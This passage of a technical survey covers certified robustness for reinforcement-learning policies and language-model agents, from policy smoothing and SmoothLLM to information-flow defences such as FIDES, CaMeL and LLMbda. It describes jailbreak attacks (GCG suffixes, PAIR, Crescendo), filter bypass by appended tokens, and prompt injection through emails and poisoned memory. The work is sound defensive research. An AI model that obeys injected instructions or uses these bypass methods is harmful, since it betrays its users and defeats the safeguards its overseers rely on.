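Policy smoothing can handle the continuous actions in Mountain Car because it needs only the total reward.

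In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average score under any allowed attack was higher than the undefended policy's score under one actual attack, at least for larger attack budgets. This comparison is the paper's main evidence that its guarantees are high enough to be useful.

At each step, the attack used the corrupted history to predict the policy's action and the clean history to estimate how bad that action would be. To save its budget, it changed the observation only if the expected loss was above a threshold.

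The same attack reduced the smoothed policies' scores much less than the certificates allow. This gap could mean that the certificates are too conservative or that the attack is weak. The attack is harder because the noise the policy will draw next is unpredictable.

A single Cartpole observation contains the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, so a policy needs only one frame. Without smoothing, a policy that read five frames was much more vulnerable than one that read a single frame. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because the five-frame policy takes 20 input numbers instead of 4, which makes the network more complex.

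Persistence is another possible explanation, because a false frame counts against the attacker's budget only once but stays in the input for up to five decisions. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and the policies also had different learning rates. An experimenter could test persistence by replacing each false frame with the true one after its first use. If the five-frame policy then became about as robust as the single-frame policy, the reuse of old frames would be the main cause.

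### Why the certificates fail in long games

In a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the smoothed policy's guarantee was no longer better than the undefended policy's score under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the proof's worst case, in which one corruption can affect all later rewards. In Pong, one bad observation can lose a point, but the next round starts almost afresh. To do the same harm per round in a game with N rounds, an attacker needs a budget √N times as large. The policy can't tolerate √N times as much noise, so the certificate weakens as the game gets longer.

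A simple example shows how much an assumption about recovery could help, and suggests a second reason for the failure. Suppose a game has 20 independent rounds, a single observation decides each one, and the noisy policy wins each with probability 0.95. Let B/σ be 2 for the whole game. (These are original calculations.)

| Basis of the guarantee | Average wins out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 19.0 |
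| Proof that uses the independence of the rounds | 17.7 |
| General theorem, exact probabilities known | 16.6 |
| General theorem, probabilities estimated from 10,000 games | 10.1 |

The proof that uses independence applies the theorem to each round separately. The attacker does the most harm by dividing the budget equally, which leaves a ratio of 2/√20 = 0.45 for each round and a success probability of 0.88. This proof is valid only if false observations from one round can't affect the next, which a proof of forgetting could help show. It can't be applied to a transformer with the whole game in its context window without further analysis.

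Most of the loss in the last row comes from the limited number of test games. The estimate uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Kumar and colleagues also used for full Pong. With 10,000 games, it lowers every success probability by about 0.014, so even a practically certain result counts as only 98.6% certain, and the theorem reduces this to 58%. Estimating each threshold separately, as they did for Cartpole, would recover much of the loss. The example shows that limited testing can weaken the guarantee more than the general worst case does, but it doesn't show that sampling caused the failure in Pong.

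Some of this problem would remain with any estimation method. If a policy succeeds in all 10,000 test runs, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. The guarantee then falls below 50% once B exceeds about 3.4 times σ, however good the policy is.

### CROP: a limit at each step

Some whole-episode proofs limit the corruption at each step instead. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε. Over H steps, the total can reach ε√H, so this attacker is a special case of one with a whole-episode budget of that size.

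One of Wu and colleagues' methods adds noise to complete runs and bounds a percentile of the total reward. For example, if an episode has 500 steps and ε is 5% of σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 13th percentile of the rewards from noisy runs without an attack (original calculation from their formula). Wu and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the noise. The policy smoothing theorem does, and it gives the same percentile against an adaptive attacker with a budget of ε√H.

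Their second method searches through the possible runs. It works in simulators without randomness that can return to an earlier state:

1. At each state, the program averages the network's value estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, and the policy takes the action with the highest average.
2. A per-decision bound gives the set of actions that a corruption of size ε could cause.
3. The program tries each of these actions in the simulator and repeats the process from the resulting states.
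4. The lowest total reward in the resulting tree is the guarantee.

This search becomes impractical when many individual decisions fail certification. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by abandoning a branch once its total reward reaches the lowest total found so far, which is valid if no reward is negative. The search can still grow exponentially, and some runs took four to five days. They limited episodes to 200 steps in Atari and to 10 in Cartpole and a driving simulator.

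The guaranteed scores were low but not trivial. In Freeway, one network was guaranteed a score of 3 at ε = 0.001, and another, trained against worst-case losses, was guaranteed a score of 2 at ε = 1.2. Here ε measures the change to the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In Pong, the search produced guarantees above zero only for small attacks. Each guarantee applies to a single starting state.

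The stated confidence level is a weakness of the search method. Each state's estimate can be wrong with probability α, which was 0.05 in the experiments. Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole result as (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of states that an attacker could corrupt. They argue that N is usually small in practice, but their attacker may corrupt every step. With N = 200, the confidence is only 0.00003. A smaller α would fix this without widening the margin of error much. Keeping 95% confidence over a million states would widen it from 1.2% to 2.9% of the range of possible values (original calculations).

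CROP treats each input as a new state with its own corruption and noise, and has no rule for frames that remain from earlier steps. This is fine for a policy that reads one frame. For a policy that reads K frames, the limit on the whole input grows to ε√K, as it did for the robot's window. The search would have to use this larger limit at each state, and the percentile bound would need a total of ε√(KH). With 20 frames, both limits are 4.5 times as large as with one. (This extension is original reasoning and ignores the shorter windows at the start of an episode.)

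### Reward certification by optimisation

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, return to a budget for the whole episode but bound the average reward directly. They consider all probability distributions over runs within a certain distance of the distribution without an attack, and find the lowest average reward among them. They convert this search over infinitely many distributions into a convex optimisation problem with only two unknowns, and estimate the averages it requires from the rewards in noisy runs.

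The analysis, like that of policy smoothing, places the whole budget on the first observation. The procedure adds new noise to the current state at each step and does not treat older frames separately, so applying it to a stack of frames requires the same care about storing the noise.

Mu and colleagues report higher guaranteed average rewards than earlier methods. Against the attacker in policy smoothing, however, such an improvement can't come from a sharper worst case. In the one-step game from the tightness appendix, suppose that the reward falls gradually as the noisy number rises, instead of dropping to zero at a threshold. A single attack then lowers the probability of reaching every reward threshold by the full amount that the theorem allows, so policy smoothing's bound on the average is exact for this game. Any other valid method that sees only the rewards from clean runs must also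 hold for this game and can't give a higher bound. With unlimited test runs, the new method could at best equal the old one, so any gain must come from making better use of a limited number of runs. (This argument is original.)

A clearer advantage is that the method handles other kinds of budget, such as limits on the sum of the absolute errors in the observations or on the number of actions that an attacker changes. When an attacker alters words, it is also more natural to limit the number of changes than their size, as smoothing methods for text prompts do.

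### CAMP: training for a better certificate

The guarantee also depends on how well the policy performs under noise, and training can improve this. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, keep policy smoothing's theorem and its whole-episode budget, but train the policy differently. They derive a rough link between the size of attack a policy can withstand and the gap in estimated value between its best and second-best actions. They then reward a larger gap during training.

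Adding this goal to ordinary training made the network overestimate values, so the method trains a second network in the usual way. The main network learns to imitate that network's choices while widening the gap.

The method was compared with ordinary training on noisy observations, using 10,000 games for each certificate. The largest improvement was in five-frame Cartpole with σ = 0.4, where the guaranteed reward doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were smaller in the Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks, and the method works only with a finite set of actions.

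The five-frame result assumes that the software adds noise to each frame once and reuses the noisy frame in later decisions. Wang and colleagues write one noise term for each step, which fits policy smoothing's rule, but the paper's main text doesn't restate this assumption. If a program instead drew new noise for all five frames at each decision, a guarantee stated for a budget of 1.0 would hold only for a budget of 0.45 (original calculation).

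In the Cartpole tests, training increased the smallest gap between the best two actions, but only from zero to at most 0.0002. Some decisions were therefore still near ties that a very small corruption could change. A certificate that required every action to stay the same would fail at those decisions. The whole-episode guarantee can still improve, because a policy can often take the second-best action for one step and keep the pole balanced.

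## Certificates for language models over many turns

Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise to sensor readings, but a language-model agent reads text, which has no natural equivalent of adding 0.3 metres. Researchers have certified language models in other ways, mostly for a single prompt. A certificate for an agent that works over many turns would have to specify five things:

1. which inputs may be wrong, by how much, and whether an attacker can change an entry after it has arrived
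2. a bound for each decision that holds after every history the agent can reach, not only on average
3. the number of steps or turns covered
4. the effect of the agent's own earlier outputs, which it reads again and may build on, as in self-conditioning
5. what happens to false information that the agent copies into a summary or a lasting memory

(The list is original and draws on the experiments and proofs above.)

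### Why average safety is not enough

Suppose the corridor robot crashes only if it makes two wrong decisions in a row, and each decision is wrong 10% of the time in tests from a fresh start. If the errors were independent, the chance of a crash would be 1%. But if both decisions were wrong whenever a false reading was in the context, and right otherwise, the chance would be 10%.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use an example with this structure to show that average limits aren't enough. They bound the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task with several ordered steps, using tests that start the agent at prepared points in the task. The bound holds only if the limit on the chance of success at each step applies after every complete history, including anything in the agent's memory. They call this the transport assumption and point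 out that the tests don't check it.

The same test results can also support a weaker guarantee when an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one published evaluation, the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues certify, under their assumptions, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task over 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, they can certify the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

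Summaries make false information harder to trace. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) shows that an agent's own summary can make text from an untrusted source look trustworthy. Memory software doesn't reliably catch such text. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing memory systems and defences are no more robust to planted passages and outdated facts than a memory-managing model with no special training.

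### Erasing text and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, protect a filter that decides whether a request is harmful. Attackers can often get a harmful request past such a filter by adding a string of odd words to the end. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. The program gives the whole prompt to the filter.
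2. It removes the last token and checks the shorter prompt, then repeats this until it has removed d tokens.
3. If the filter flags any version, the program treats the prompt as harmful.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The attack therefore can't hide a request that the filter would have caught without the added tokens, and the proof doesn't require analyzing the network. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without an attack. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier, which was tested on a smaller set. With these filters and up to 20 tokens erased, the method also passed about 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

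The computation required rises quickly when the added text can be anywhere. For one inserted block, the number of versions to check is roughly the prompt length times d, so a 200-token insertion in a 10,000-token transcript needs about 2 million checks (original calculation). For scattered tokens, the number grows exponentially with d, and the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt with d = 6.

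For agents, the main obstacle is the scope of the guarantee rather than the computation it requires. The guarantee applies when removing the attacker's text leaves a request that the filter classifies as harmful. An attack on an agent often starts from a harmless request, so removing the poisoned tool result leaves a harmless transcript, which the filter passes. A false result can also replace a true one. If a false 4 metres replaces the correct 1 metre, erasing it doesn't restore the correct value. The method defines the allowed corruption precisely, but only for a single prompt, and the definition doesn't include a horizon, earlier outputs or stored memory.

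Erasure could still be useful in another form. Suppose an agent recomputes its action with each tool result removed in turn, and acts only if the action never changes. If one result is false, the action must then be one that the agent would also have chosen without it. This would take only one extra model call per result. But the argument fails if the agent has already copied the false result into its reasoning or notes. The agent would also refuse to act on any fact that appears only once, such as the cue in a T-Maze. (This variant is original reasoning, not a method from the paper.)

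### Voting over damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses randomness instead. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes q% of the characters in each at random and gives every copy to the model. A judge program decides whether each response is harmful, and the defence returns one of the responses whose verdict matches the majority.

This works well against GCG, an attack that searches for a nonsense suffix, because such suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

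The certificate assumes k-instability, meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the suffix have changed. For a given k, the chance that a random copy defeats the attack can be found by counting, and the binomial formula then gives the chance that the vote defeats it.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found it didn't hold. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but not to zero. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, a 240-character prompt has a 100-character suffix, the program changes 24 characters, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. They conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95% guarantee.

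By their formula, ten copies would actually give about 99.998%, and two would give 99.5% (original calculations). These figures are too high because the formula needs a limit for the particular attack in use, while ε comes from a curve fitted to results over many attacks. The problem with averages therefore recurs within a single prompt. If 5% of suffixes always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is also 5%, but no amount of voting stops the suffixes that work. The defence would then succeed 95% of the time against a randomly chosen suffix, but never against an attacker who knows which ones work.

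Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they tested only 7-billion-parameter models. Like erase-and-check, both versions of the certificate cover a single prompt.

### Why character edits are a poor match for a false tool result

A false tool result usually reads like ordinary text, so adding typos does little to stop it from misleading a model. If "the path is clear for 4 metres" is still intelligible with a few misspellings, the model will still treat it as true. Results on PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prompts, give some evidence of this. Robey and colleagues used typos to cut its success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

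Random edits also damage true results. If a program changes 10% of the characters, a three-digit reading stays intact in about 73% of the copies (original calculation).

The number of edited characters is also a poor measure of how much harm a change can do. Changing "1 metre" to "4 metre" takes one edit and could cause a crash, while rewording a whole web page takes thousands of edits and may change nothing that matters. A limit of five edits therefore includes some of the worst errors and excludes many harmless changes, as well as most entirely false pages.

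If a robot gets its distance from a single tool, even a perfect verifier couldn't prove that its action stays the same under every one-character edit, because a robot that uses its sensor should act differently when the reading changes from 1 metre to 4. The certificate would have to prove a different property, for example that the robot never drives fast based on only one reading.

### Multiplying safety over turns

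*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to whole conversations. At each turn, the attacker sees the conversation so far and sends a message that differs from a reference message by at most a few character edits. The model replies, and both messages become part of the conversation's state. The goal is a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe for k turns against the worst such attacker.

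The simplest lower bound on the probability of staying safe for k turns is p^k, where p is the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over every safe state and every allowed message. The proof multiplies conditional probabilities. If all earlier turns were safe, the next is safe with probability at least p, so the turns don't have to be independent.

With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. An engineer who wants at least 90% safety can allow only two turns.

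The bound is valid only if p is the lowest value after any history. Suppose instead that p is an average, with 5% of all conversations becoming unsafe at each turn. A different 5% could fail at each of 20 turns, so that every conversation fails, even though the bound would be 0.95^20, or about 0.36 (original calculation).

In theory, the bound meets several of the listed requirements. It has an explicit horizon, covers every history and includes the model's earlier replies in the state. But the state is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from the conversation, while the model's input is the full text. If two transcripts have the same embedding but lead to different replies, the proof doesn't describe the real model. The framework also has no rule for summaries or for memory that outlasts the conversation.

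Liu, Chong and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. In their example, every turn leads to a new random state that is safe with probability p, whatever came before, so the chance of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k. As with policy smoothing, the worst case involves no memory, so the bound can't be raised by proving that a model forgets.

### Dividing conversations into modes

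To improve on p^k, the framework groups similar conversations into clusters called modes. Each mode has its own lowest probability that a conversation stays safe and in that mode, and each kind of move between modes has a separate safety probability. A program multiplies these probabilities along every possible path and takes the lowest result.

In one of the paper's examples, a conversation lasts 20 turns and changes mode three times. Safety is 0.98 for a turn within a mode and 0.7 for a change of mode, so the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. The paper compares this with 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and concludes that modes double the bound.

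These numbers can't all be exact. If some change of mode is safe with probability only 0.7, then the lowest probability over all states and messages is at most 0.7, not 0.9. The simple bound is then 0.7^20, or 0.0008, which makes the improvement look much larger. But an attacker who can change the mode at every turn reduces the mode bound to 0.0008 too (original calculations), so the whole gain comes from allowing only three changes. Modes would be useful if software enforced this limit, for instance by ending a conversation that changes topic too often, but without enforcement an attacker has no reason to respect it.

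The theorem also requires the modes to cover every safe state. In the experiments, a program finds the modes by clustering 500 safe conversations. It draws each boundary to include the nearest 90% of the cluster, so about a tenth of even these conversations fall outside their own cluster's boundary. An attacker would look for states further out, and Liu, Chong and colleagues acknowledge that the modes may not cover these states.

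### Safety persistence

The framework's other addition is safety persistence, which means that a safety margin survives from one turn to the next. This kind of persistence is desirable and differs from the persistence of a corrupted observation, since a conversation could have either without the other.

The margin is the distance between the current state and the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from every safe state and under every allowed attack, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and has a margin at least 1 − α times the current one. Multiplying over k turns gives the bound β^k. According to the paper, this improves on p^k whenever β is greater than p.

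With exact values, β can never be greater than p. The event for β requires the next state to be safe and to keep enough of its margin, while the event for p requires only that it is safe. Adding a condition can't make an event more likely. This holds for every state and attack, so it also holds for the worst case, and β^k is at most p^k. The paper's proof uses the containment of the persistence event in the event of staying safe, but does not include this conclusion.

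The bound also contains no α. Shrinking the margin almost to zero makes the extra condition easier to meet, but raises β to p at best, and β^k still falls exponentially with k. With β = 0.98, it is 0.82 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 50.

An apparent gain must therefore come from how the two numbers are estimated, or from a p that is lower than necessary. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the paper reports β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, which give 0.31 and 0.29 over five turns. According to an appendix, β comes from 100 sampled state-message pairs in each mode. The program sets α so that about 95% of the safe samples keep enough margin, then counts the safe samples that do. This makes β about 5% lower than the share of samples that were safe.

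A β of 0.79 thus implies that at least 83% of the samples were safe. Using that share directly would give 0.40 over five turns, more than the paper's best bound of 0.36 (original calculations). The 0.40 is not a valid certificate, because the 83% is also an average, but the comparison shows that the margin condition lowers the bound and that the gain over p^k comes from the sampling.

The formula that combines modes with persistence has a similar problem. It simplifies to the mode bound multiplied by β once for every change of mode, so it can't exceed the mode bound. Yet for the same model over five turns, the paper reports 0.34 for modes alone and 0.36 for the combination. The combined figures are the paper's headline results, and they can't follow from the theorem if the inputs are the same.

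Persistence can be proved without sampling if there is a limit on how far the state can move in one turn. If the margin is larger than that limit, the next state must be safe. Liu, Chong and colleagues prove such a result, but note that in many practical settings the possible movement is too large and the bound becomes zero.

### What the experiments on six models establish

The experiments used six models, none newer than 2024, and allowed up to five character edits per message. The table compares the simple bound and the framework's bound with the measured share of conversations that stayed safe under attack.

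| Model | p^k, 5 turns | Framework, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Framework, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
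| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Measured safety was higher than the framework's bound in every case, which the paper presents as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because a lower bound has to hold against the strongest allowed attack. The tested attack used prewritten templates that moved from harmless questions to a harmful one, with random character edits added. It was modelled on Crescendo, which adapts to the model's replies and, as the paper notes, almost always succeeded in fewer than ten turns. Crescendo itself exceeds the five-edit limit, so its success doesn't contradict the bounds, but the bounds don't guarantee safety against it.

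The inputs to the bounds are also estimated from samples. For each mode, the program tries 100 randomly edited prompts and records how often the response is safe. The attacker in the theorem, however, picks the worst edit in the worst state. A confidence interval accounts for the small sample, but it still describes the average over random edits rather than the worst case.

A test of this size would prove little about long conversations, even if the model stayed safe in all 100 samples. The 95% lower confidence limit on its safety per turn would be 0.970, which gives a lower limit of only 0.22 on its chance of staying safe for 50 turns. Certifying 95% safety over 50 turns would take about 2,900 samples without a failure, all drawn from the worst state and message (original calculations), and nobody has a general method for finding that state.

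The five-edit limit itself excludes most of what can go wrong in an agent's context. It covers user messages but not tool results, and paraphrases and new false claims need more than five edits. (One of the paper's examples of an allowed change deletes the word "detailed", which already takes at least eight.)

### Certifying an average over conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a language model is to produce a catastrophic response, rather than certifying its worst case. They define a probability distribution over conversations, draw samples from it and compute a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophic response. They argue that a yes-or-no guarantee can't distinguish one model from another, because some conversation will lead any model to produce something catastrophic.

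The conversations come from a graph that links related questions. In one version, the next question tends to move closer to a harmful goal if the model answers and further away if it refuses. The model's own replies stay in the context, so the measurement includes their effect on later turns. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval reached 70%, which is strong evidence of danger. A low upper end would be much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker doesn't have to draw conversations from the same distribution.

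*BEAVER* (2025) gives certain bounds for a single fixed prompt and statistical bounds for a range of prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) accounts for the way changing one generated token changes the probabilities of all later ones. It offers certificates for single tokens, phrases and several turns against corrupted training data, but not against corrupted context.

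### Bounding what the agent can do

A certificate can avoid the transcript altogether by assuming that the model always makes the worst choice open to it. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, bound the chance that an agent causes irreversible harm within T tool calls:

1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory.
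2. A program called a shield lists the types of tool call that the agent may make for each combination of facts. Stopping is always allowed.
3. From logs of earlier runs, another program estimates how each type of call changes the facts and adds a margin for estimation error.
4. It works backwards from the last call, assuming at each step that the agent makes the most dangerous call allowed.

The result holds for any model, any transcript and any context window length. A poisoned web page, a false summary or the model's own earlier mistake can make the model choose badly, but the bound already allows for the worst choice. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, the agents caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

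However, the facts must contain everything relevant to what a call will do. If the rest of the history can still change the probabilities of a call's outcomes by a total of η, the bound rises by up to Tη/2. For T = 20 calls and η = 0.02, that adds 0.2 to the certified risk (original calculation), which would make most certificates useless. The bound also covers only the irreversible harms that the engineer listed, so an agent could give a wrong answer in every episode and still satisfy it.

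The facts the shield uses must also be true. Suppose a robot's shield blocks it from speeding up when an obstacle is within 2 metres. If the shield gets the distance from the same faulty sensor, the false reading of 4 metres will stop it from blocking the action. This is an inference from the method's assumptions. The shield needs to get its facts from a source that a corrupted observation can't affect.

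## Guarantees from limiting what untrusted content can influence

Like Baheri and Wei's shield, some systems restrict what an agent can do instead of proving how its model reacts to false content. They also track where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted content can't affect certain decisions. For example, a false web page could stay in the transcript for a thousand steps without being able to trigger a payment.

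Most of this work concerns prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in a web page, email or tool result. The same methods apply to false statements, though they prevent fewer of the resulting harms.

### Labelling data by its source

The technique, information-flow control, comes from computer security research of the 1970s. Software attaches a label to every piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret. Only integrity labels matter for corrupted observations.

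Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a basic version for agents:

1. When a tool returns data, the software labels it by source. The user's request starts as trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted.
2. The software adds the data to the transcript. If any entry is untrusted, so is the transcript as a whole.
3. The model's response inherits the transcript's label, because nobody can tell exactly which entries influenced it.
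4. Before any tool call that could do harm, the software checks the labels and refuses the call if it depends on untrusted data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. The model may obey, but the software blocks the message because the model has read an untrusted email.

The ideal guarantee is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change a protected output. If the agent runs twice with the same request and random numbers but different untrusted emails, the protected outputs must be identical. Unlike the certificates for sensor readings, this guarantee has no perturbation budget, so it holds even if the attacker rewrites every untrusted email entirely.

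The basic version also blocks the summary the user wanted. One untrusted entry stops every later protected action. Trimming the transcript doesn't help, because the model's own later messages have inherited the label.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, avoid much of this problem with a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The language model that plans and calls tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that can't call tools.

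FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built, replaces each untrusted result with a variable name. To summarise three emails and send the result, the planner asks for the emails and receives a variable name. It tells the quarantined model to summarise that variable, then sends the summary, which is in a second variable. An attacker can affect the text of the summary, but not the choice of tool or recipient.

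Sometimes the plan depends on untrusted content, as when the agent should create a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can allow the planner to act on that one bit. Strict noninterference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for practical agents. They prove a weaker property that covers direct copying of data but not influence through the choice of tool calls.

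*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes a complete Python program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

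| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The averages are 84%, 42% and 50% (original calculation). Some of the loss came from the model using variables badly, and a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

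The attack in the test succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against an agent with label checks. The count of zero excludes attacks that only changed the text of a message, as well as actions that the policy allowed. Costa and colleagues also labelled a data field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, so the test did not measure what happens when labels are wrong.

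### Machine-checked proofs for agent programs

Labels are hard to track correctly because untrusted data can affect a variable that the program never changes. Suppose a flag called "clear" starts as true, and a program sets it to false only if an untrusted distance reading is below 2 metres. The corridor robot's false reading of 4 metres makes the program skip that step, so the flag stays true. If the software updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, the flag also keeps its trusted label.

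*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL, using a secret bank balance as an example. The paper also finds that CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover the loop that restarts failed programs, so an attacker who can observe whether each attempt was blocked could extract a secret one bit at a time.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The conversation with the model has its own label, and programs can control it with three operations:

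- A prompt adds a message to the conversation and gets the model's response.
- A fork runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result.
- A clear operation empties the conversation.

In LLMbda, a program builds a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking about the untrusted email there. The email never enters the main conversation, and the answer comes back with an untrusted label. To prevent leaks like the one through the flag, LLMbda stops any program that tries to add to a trusted conversation after untrusted data has determined which branch the program takes.

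The main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that involve chance. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs and the program always finishes, every trusted outcome has the same probability in both. If the program sometimes gets stuck or runs forever, the untrusted inputs may affect how often that happens. For example, if it fails to finish 2% of the time with one email and 6% with another, the probability of any trusted outcome can differ by at most 6 percentage points (original calculation from the paper's definition).

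The proof compares the real program with an imaginary one:

1. The imaginary program skips any part of the computation as soon as it depends on untrusted data, and puts an empty value in its place.
2. It never uses the untrusted data, so both sets of inputs give it the same distribution of trusted outcomes.
3. Every trusted outcome is at least as likely in the imaginary program as in the real one, because skipping a step can't make the program get stuck.
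4. The two real distributions therefore both fit under the same imaginary one, and they can differ only by the probability of not finishing.

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, regardless of how the model responds to an attack. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, and the verified code includes the program that runs the agents. The developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

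LLMbda also has an "endorse" operation, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't leak secrets, but a program loses the protection against false data wherever it uses the operation. The full guarantee against corrupted observations therefore applies only to programs that never endorse anything.

They tested an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each task and three runs of each combination. Randori first writes and debugs its program with made-up tool results, so that untrusted error messages can't influence the final program. The table shows the results for MiMo-v2.5, the only model they tested with all four versions.

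| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | 54% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 38% | 0 of 357 |

Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. But in about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so separating the planner from the untrusted text usually stops it without any label checks.

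The difference in completed tasks is less certain because, with only 16 tasks, the 95% intervals extend more than 20 points on either side. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data, which probably explains part of its advantage. CaMeL's drop is large here, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on the whole benchmark as comparable to that of undefended agents.

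### Labels in summaries and long-term memory

Labels protect a long-running agent only if they stay with information when the agent rewrites or stores it. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. A saved false claim could then return in the next session with no sign that it came from an untrusted page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names this failure and proposes the rule that storing information must never give it more authority than its source had.

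In the earlier example, the corridor robot's false note from step 12, "clear for 4 metres", outlasted the conversation that produced it. Suppose the software labels the distance tool's output as untrusted. If the note keeps that label, reading it makes the new conversation untrusted too, and the software still won't raise the speed limit. The software can raise the limit based on the false note if the label is lost.

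The drawback is that untrusted labels tend to spread. A summary of ten trusted entries and one untrusted entry has to be untrusted as a whole, and after enough summaries, little trusted memory may be left. *AgentKernel* (2026) reduces the problem by labelling each memory entry separately instead of giving a whole session its worst label. It also records where each entry came from. If an engineer later learns that the distance tool was faulty at step 10, such a record could help find the note from step 12 as well as the original reading. (This use is an inference from the design.)

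An agent also needs some way to start trusting information that turns out to be right. In *PerMIT* (2026), stored entries never change. The system displays an untrusted entry, and if a person or a checking program confirms it, the system stores a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. All the protection depends on that confirmation, so if a person approves the false value of 4 metres, it becomes trusted.

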